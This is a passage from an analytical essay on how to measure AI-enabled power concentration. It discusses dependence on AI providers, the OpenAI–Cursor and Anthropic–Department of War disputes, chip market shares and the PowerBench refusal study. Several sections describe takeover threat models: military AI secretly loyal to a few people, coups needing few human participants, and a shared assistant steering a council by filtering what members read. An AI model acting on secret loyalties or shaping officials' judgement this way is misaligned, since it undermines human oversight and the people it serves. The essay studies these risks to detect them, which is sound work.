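The persuasion experiments have already done part of this. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied who people talked to and measured how far their attitudes and donations moved. They also examined whether people noticed false claims, but they didn't insert the errors at random, so other differences between conversations could have affected the result. Their participants were also meeting a persuader for the first time, rather than asking for advice from an assistant they had learned to trust. A 2023 study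 by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, is closer to everyday use. It found that people who wrote with the help of a language model that favoured certain opinions expressed those opinions more often in their writing.

None of the four main studies described here took an assistant away from people who relied on it and measured what they could still do. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being. Measuring well-being can help show whether an assistant benefits people, but not how well they would cope without it. Sharma and colleagues recommend more randomised trials, as do Sturgeon and colleagues, who suggest studying whether assistants that encourage learning have the intended effect on students.

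Even a well-run trial could estimate guaranteed value only roughly, because whether people reject a slightly worse clinic may not predict whether they would follow disastrous advice about an illness. Taking the assistant away briefly would also show only what people can do without it now, not whether using it made them less able. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign who starts using the assistant, then test both groups without it months later.

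The hardest thing to test is the dependence of a whole town, as in the withdrawal case. A resident who loses access for a week in a trial can ask a neighbour to make the booking for her, but if the company withdrew from the town, the neighbour would lose access too. Researchers would have to compare whole towns, perhaps after an outage that affected only some of them, and look at what the residents, clinics and employers did.

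## Can these measures detect AI-enabled control over institutions?

An outage that cut off a whole town would show how its clinics and employers cope, as well as its residents. An institution can lose options that none of its members lose, because what it can do depends on its rules, contracts and staff. A hospital may be legally free to leave its supplier but have nobody who knows how to move its records.

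For an institution that relies on an AI system, the most important options are changing supplier, refusing new terms, reversing a decision and working without the system. The institution can lose the ability to do these things while the rules still allow them. Suppose the town council uses the assistant to decide who gets housing benefit, then dismisses the staff who used to assess claims. The council can still lawfully overrule the assistant, but it has nobody left to work out which decisions to overrule. Recording how long each option would take and how much it would cost is therefore more useful than recording whether the rules allow it.

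*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains how leaving a provider becomes harder over time. A customer adapts its data, working routines, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products, and has to redo all of this to move to another. Having several products to choose from may not help if they all run on the same cloud service or chips, as with the two companies that shared a supplier. Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. All four conditions can hold before the provider has harmed anyone.

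An institution can also gain options while its members lose them. A mayor whose benefit office runs on software can change the rules overnight without persuading 40 assessors to apply them. If we treated the town hall as a single actor, we would record its new options but not the assessors' lost ability to refuse.

### Seizure, gradual loss and entrenchment

Staff who can refuse are an obstacle to anyone who wants to take over an institution. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a coup normally needs many people to take part or stand aside, but a group with enough capable AI systems might need hardly anyone. Developers might train military systems to obey a head of state instead of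 the law, or secretly make them loyal to a few people, or an attacker might hack them. 80,000 Hours concedes that these scenarios may sound far-fetched, and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies today.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone planning it. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that governments have an economic reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because they then work better and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue instead, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued.

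*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes these two accounts by whether anyone is trying to concentrate power. We can't distinguish them by speed, because politicians could carry out a secret plan over ten years, while competition between companies could disempower most people within months. The same notes also say that power could move to a large number of AI systems without becoming concentrated. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index that listed only people would not show this shift. If 100 people had equal power and each lost 95% of it to AI systems, the index would still be 0.01.

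The definition in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both planned and unplanned routes. It has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The signs to look for differ between accounts.

| Account | Early signs | Late signs |
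|---|---|---|
| Seizure by a small group | AI systems answer to a person instead of an office, and fewer people could stop an order by refusing | The group controls the government or army |
| Gradual loss of influence | More tax comes from AI companies, and officials stop checking AI decisions | Governments can ignore citizens without losing revenue or staff |
| Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment | A few actors have much better AI or hardware than everyone else | Most people lose political or economic influence and cannot regain it |

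Stead and Hobbs think that an actor must exercise its power to cause harm. This is reasonable in a definition of an extreme outcome, but it makes the full definition a poor early warning. In the withdrawal case, the company has acquired power and the town has become dependent on it, which Stead and Hobbs list as a form of entrenchment, but their second condition would not hold until the company used its power. It is better to measure the three parts of the definition separately.

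### OpenAI and Cursor

Two disputes in 2026 show how the measures work on real institutions. One began when SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed hands, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days.

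OpenAI could end Cursor's direct access to its models, but Cursor had other models to offer. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reported that programmers could install OpenAI's own extension, switch to a rival model such as Claude, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their account to Cursor. A direct account would not work with several features, including autocomplete and background agents.

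The 5% figure doesn't show how much any one programmer stood to lose. Every programmer might send one request in 20 to OpenAI, or one programmer in 20 might send all their requests there. For 100 programmers who each make 20 requests, the total loss is 100 requests either way. If we square each person's loss before adding, the total is 100 when everyone loses one request and 2,000 when five people lose all 20.

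Again, how much Cursor lost from the refusal to supply future models depends on the baseline. Cursor had never offered Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, so it was no worse off than the day before the announcement. But it would be at a disadvantage to rival coding tools that got Astra, and that disadvantage could grow each month.

On 27 August, a measure of actual welfare would have shown only benefits. Programmers had more models to choose from, and Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". But the cancellation clause was already in the contract, and the sale had led people to worry that OpenAI and Anthropic might withdraw. Anyone who had read the contract and asked what it allowed OpenAI to do would have found the danger before it affected any users.

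OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get the GPT-6 models, including Astra, in return for stronger protections on how it used the models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relayed guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI to rent its data centres.

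If those guesses are right, OpenAI's power over Cursor was expensive to use, and Harsanyi includes that cost in any measure of power. But OpenAI may still have used the threat to get the terms it wanted. We can't calculate Dahl's M, because neither company has published the new protections and we don't know what SpaceX would have accepted in August without a deadline. A count of the existing models that Cursor lost would give 0 even if the threat worked.

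### Anthropic and the Department of War

The other dispute was between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

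On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company.

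Each side accused the other of having too much control. The department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The court found that the company had no technical means to do so. Once the department has a copy of a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

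Anthropic still had some power over its government customers. It could decline to supply later models, and how it trained a model affected which requests the model would refuse. In 2025 its commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to fix this. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. If the department had agreed and had no other supplier, some of its decisions would have depended on Anthropic's answer. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

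The government could close off far more of Anthropic's options. Its orders covered all federal sales and every company that did business with the military. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days. These periods are evidence of how quickly each body thought it could manage without Anthropic, but they don't show how much its work suffered. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the president's order, which suggests it did not already have a complete list.

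Even so, the threat did not make Anthropic drop the two restrictions, so Dahl's M for that demand is close to 0. Harsanyi's measure of strength would be high, because Anthropic stood to lose so much by refusing. His point about threats also applies, because when this one failed, the government had to carry it out and lose a model that Hegseth had said had "exquisite capabilities". By April, White House officials were discussing how they might work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

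A welfare measure would have given little warning of this, because both sides were gaining from the relationship. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and apart from the argument over restrictions, the company had heard only praise from government customers.

Someone who listed the government's legal powers would have had some warning but underestimated the danger. The law that Hegseth cited only lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but he and the president also excluded Anthropic from other agencies and barred contractors from trading with it. A court first intervened 27 days later, on 26 March. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process.

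The ruling did not end the dispute. The department had also designated Anthropic under a second, broader law, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a law firm's note from before the August judgment. In April, an appeals court refused to suspend the department's designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). After the August ruling, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quoted Michael saying the designation still stood.

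The measures show that the government could do much more to Anthropic than Anthropic could do to the government, but not whether a company should be able to attach such conditions to its products.

### Shares of chips and computing

Contracts and court records give this kind of detail only for single relationships, and often only after a dispute. Tracking a whole industry requires cruder indicators, most commonly shares of hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity.

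From these figures we can calculate the lowest possible value of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at each level, on the scale that US agencies use. It is about 6,900 for AI chips and 8,100 for making advanced semiconductors, both far above the agencies' threshold of 1,800. For computing capacity, it is only about 1,480, if the three companies split their two-thirds share equally. If one of them held half the world's capacity and the other two held a sixth between them, the index would be at least 2,600. We would need each company's share to know whether computing passes the threshold.

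Hardware is only what Dahl calls a base of power, and these shares would have been little help in understanding either dispute. OpenAI could threaten Cursor because of a contract clause. The US government doesn't appear in the hardware figures, yet it closed more options than any company did. The shares are better evidence for Stead and Hobbs's first condition, because a small group could use a large lead in chips or computing to gain other kinds of power.

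### Adoption rates and rubber-stamping

Adoption rates show how widely people use AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that they don't distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone in a company uses AI to write all their code, they may get more done while still deciding what to build, or they may have lost the ability to understand and change their own product. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI in particular jobs.

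The same post warns against relying on formal measures of empowerment. Someone with a remote control for the universe is not very powerful if she doesn't know what the buttons do. An institution could be in a similar position if its AI system had hundreds of settings that nobody on its staff understood. The post therefore suggests also testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behavior.

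For institutions, the most useful check the post suggests is whether officials simply approve whatever the AI recommends. Approval rates are a poor guide to this. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations about housing benefit and 20 of them are wrong. An official who catches every mistake approves 98%, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. If the council secretly adds 50 obviously bad recommendations, the careful official should reject nearly all of them, while the other will approve all 50. (Someone would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a claimant.)

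A commenter on the post notes that this test will mostly find the failures its designers expect. Officials may also spot a mistake but keep quiet because they fear being held liable, or the institution may be slow to act on what they report. A council should therefore record how many bad decisions it reverses, and how quickly. The test also needs reviewers who don't share the officials' habits. If everyone in the benefit office has learned from the assistant what a deserving claimant looks like, the people who design the bad cases may make the same mistakes as those who review them.

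### PowerBench

Another possible indicator is whom AI models are willing to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. Each request would let the user gain power without taking it from anyone, make someone else lose power without the user gaining it, or let the user take power from someone else, which the paper calls power grabbing. The study also included 192 requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still decline. An AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 88% of the 60 answers they checked.

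| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| User gains power, nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power, user doesn't gain it | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| No power shifts (comparison requests) | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing more often than the other two kinds of power shift. They refused it in 13.8% of cases when an individual would lose power and in 41.3% when a whole society would. The refusal rate for power grabbing was also 6 percentage points higher than the sum of the rates for its two parts, the user's gain and the other side's loss. Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models may be resisting the entrenchment of power.

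When the researchers varied who was asking, models were somewhat readier to help other countries' users take power from people in the United States than to help US users take power from others. They slightly favoured US users when nobody would lose. These differences were small and did not depend on whether the model's developer was American or Chinese. In a comparison of the US and its allies with China and its allies, average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal on power-shifting requests roughly doubled. Individual models also refused more in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancelled out across models.

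The results are relevant to seizures of power because an AI system's refusal to help could replace an official's refusal. But the tests measured only the answer to a single message, the requests didn't involve harmful or illegal means, and the models answered with their reasoning mode switched off. So the results can't show how a model would respond to a persistent user or to a real plot.

Refusal rates also don't measure concentration, and Martorell and colleagues say they have not measured how power actually flows. Suppose an assistant never refuses anybody, so its refusal rate is 0. If 100 shopkeepers all use it to take customers from one another, their gains may cancel out, but if only one can afford it, he may end up with the whole market. Even an assistant that refused every attempt to take power could still belong to a company that the whole town depended on. 80,000 Hours notes that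 companies already use some models internally without releasing them, so a test of public models may not cover the ones that a small group inside a company would use.

### Control that the measures notice late

Measures of actual welfare are slowest to detect a gradual loss of influence. Suppose the withdrawal case develops over five years. Each resident's welfare stays at 8, while her guaranteed value falls from 6 to 3. The council may even be better off, because the company pays more tax each year and public services improve. If the company eventually supplies 70% of the council's revenue, councillors will find it very hard to oppose the company, even though nobody's welfare will have fallen.

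Option counts are slowest to detect AI control over officials when the system has shaped their judgement. 80,000 Hours imagines a government council whose AI systems, all built by one company, draft most proposals, assess the alternatives and filter what members read. The members keep all their votes, so a count of their options shows no loss. A behavioural measure such as M can detect this influence better. If nine councillors are each equally likely to vote for or against a motion, it passes half the time. If advice from a shared assistant makes each one 60% likely to vote for it, it passes 73% of the time. The assistant's M is 0.1 for each councillor and 0.23 for the council.

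But to estimate those probabilities, we need to know how councillors vote without the advice. If every council in the country uses the same assistant, there is no town like East Chicago to compare with Gary. A study of votes also won't reveal proposals the assistant never drafted, which is the problem Bachrach and Baratz raised about grievances that never reach the council. Researchers could ask a group without access to the assistant to draft its own proposals, then check which ones the assistant left out.

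Every measure might miss a secret seizure of power until it happened. If military systems were secretly loyal to one person, the official chain of command would look the same as before, soldiers and citizens would be no worse off, and the systems would obey lawful orders normally. But we can estimate in advance how many people would have to cooperate, even without knowing whom the systems would obey. A commander who needs 200 soldiers to carry out an unlawful order would have to find only five willing people if five technicians could do it with automated weapons. The number needed could fall long before anyone planned a coup.

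### Do competition and law keep providers in check?

Someone could reasonably conclude from the two disputes that providers have rather little power over institutions. Cursor had other models, and OpenAI backed down. The Department of War had other suppliers, and a court ruled for Anthropic against the government. 80,000 Hours also notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income, and that continued competition could give consumers access to increasingly capable models. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* doubts that rich democracies would abandon citizens whose labour they no longer needed, because Norway stayed democratic after growing wealthy from oil. The commenter concedes that this is only one case, and that oil provides far less than 95% of Norway's income.

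The argument is convincing for customers who can switch. A provider that handles 5% of a customer's traffic and has several close rivals has little power over that customer, and a measure that shows otherwise is probably counting the wrong thing. The argument is weaker for a customer that has lost the staff or records it would need to leave, or whose alternatives all depend on the same supplier. Legal action also takes time. Anthropic waited 27 days for a first ruling and six months for a judgment, and a smaller company might not have survived that long. In Cursor's case, the contract itself gave OpenAI the right to leave.

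Competition among AI providers can also shift power to the customer. Hegseth could reject Anthropic's two restrictions partly because other vendors had not asked for them. The more suppliers a government has, the less any one of them can limit what it does with AI, including to its own citizens. Competition therefore reduces concentration among providers but may make it easier for a government to concentrate its own power.

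Before a dispute begins, an institution can test whether it could really switch. Every month, the town council could have its staff assess a random sample of housing claims without the assistant, and record how long they take and how many they get wrong. If this unassisted work gets slower each year, the council is becoming more dependent on the company, whatever its contract allows.
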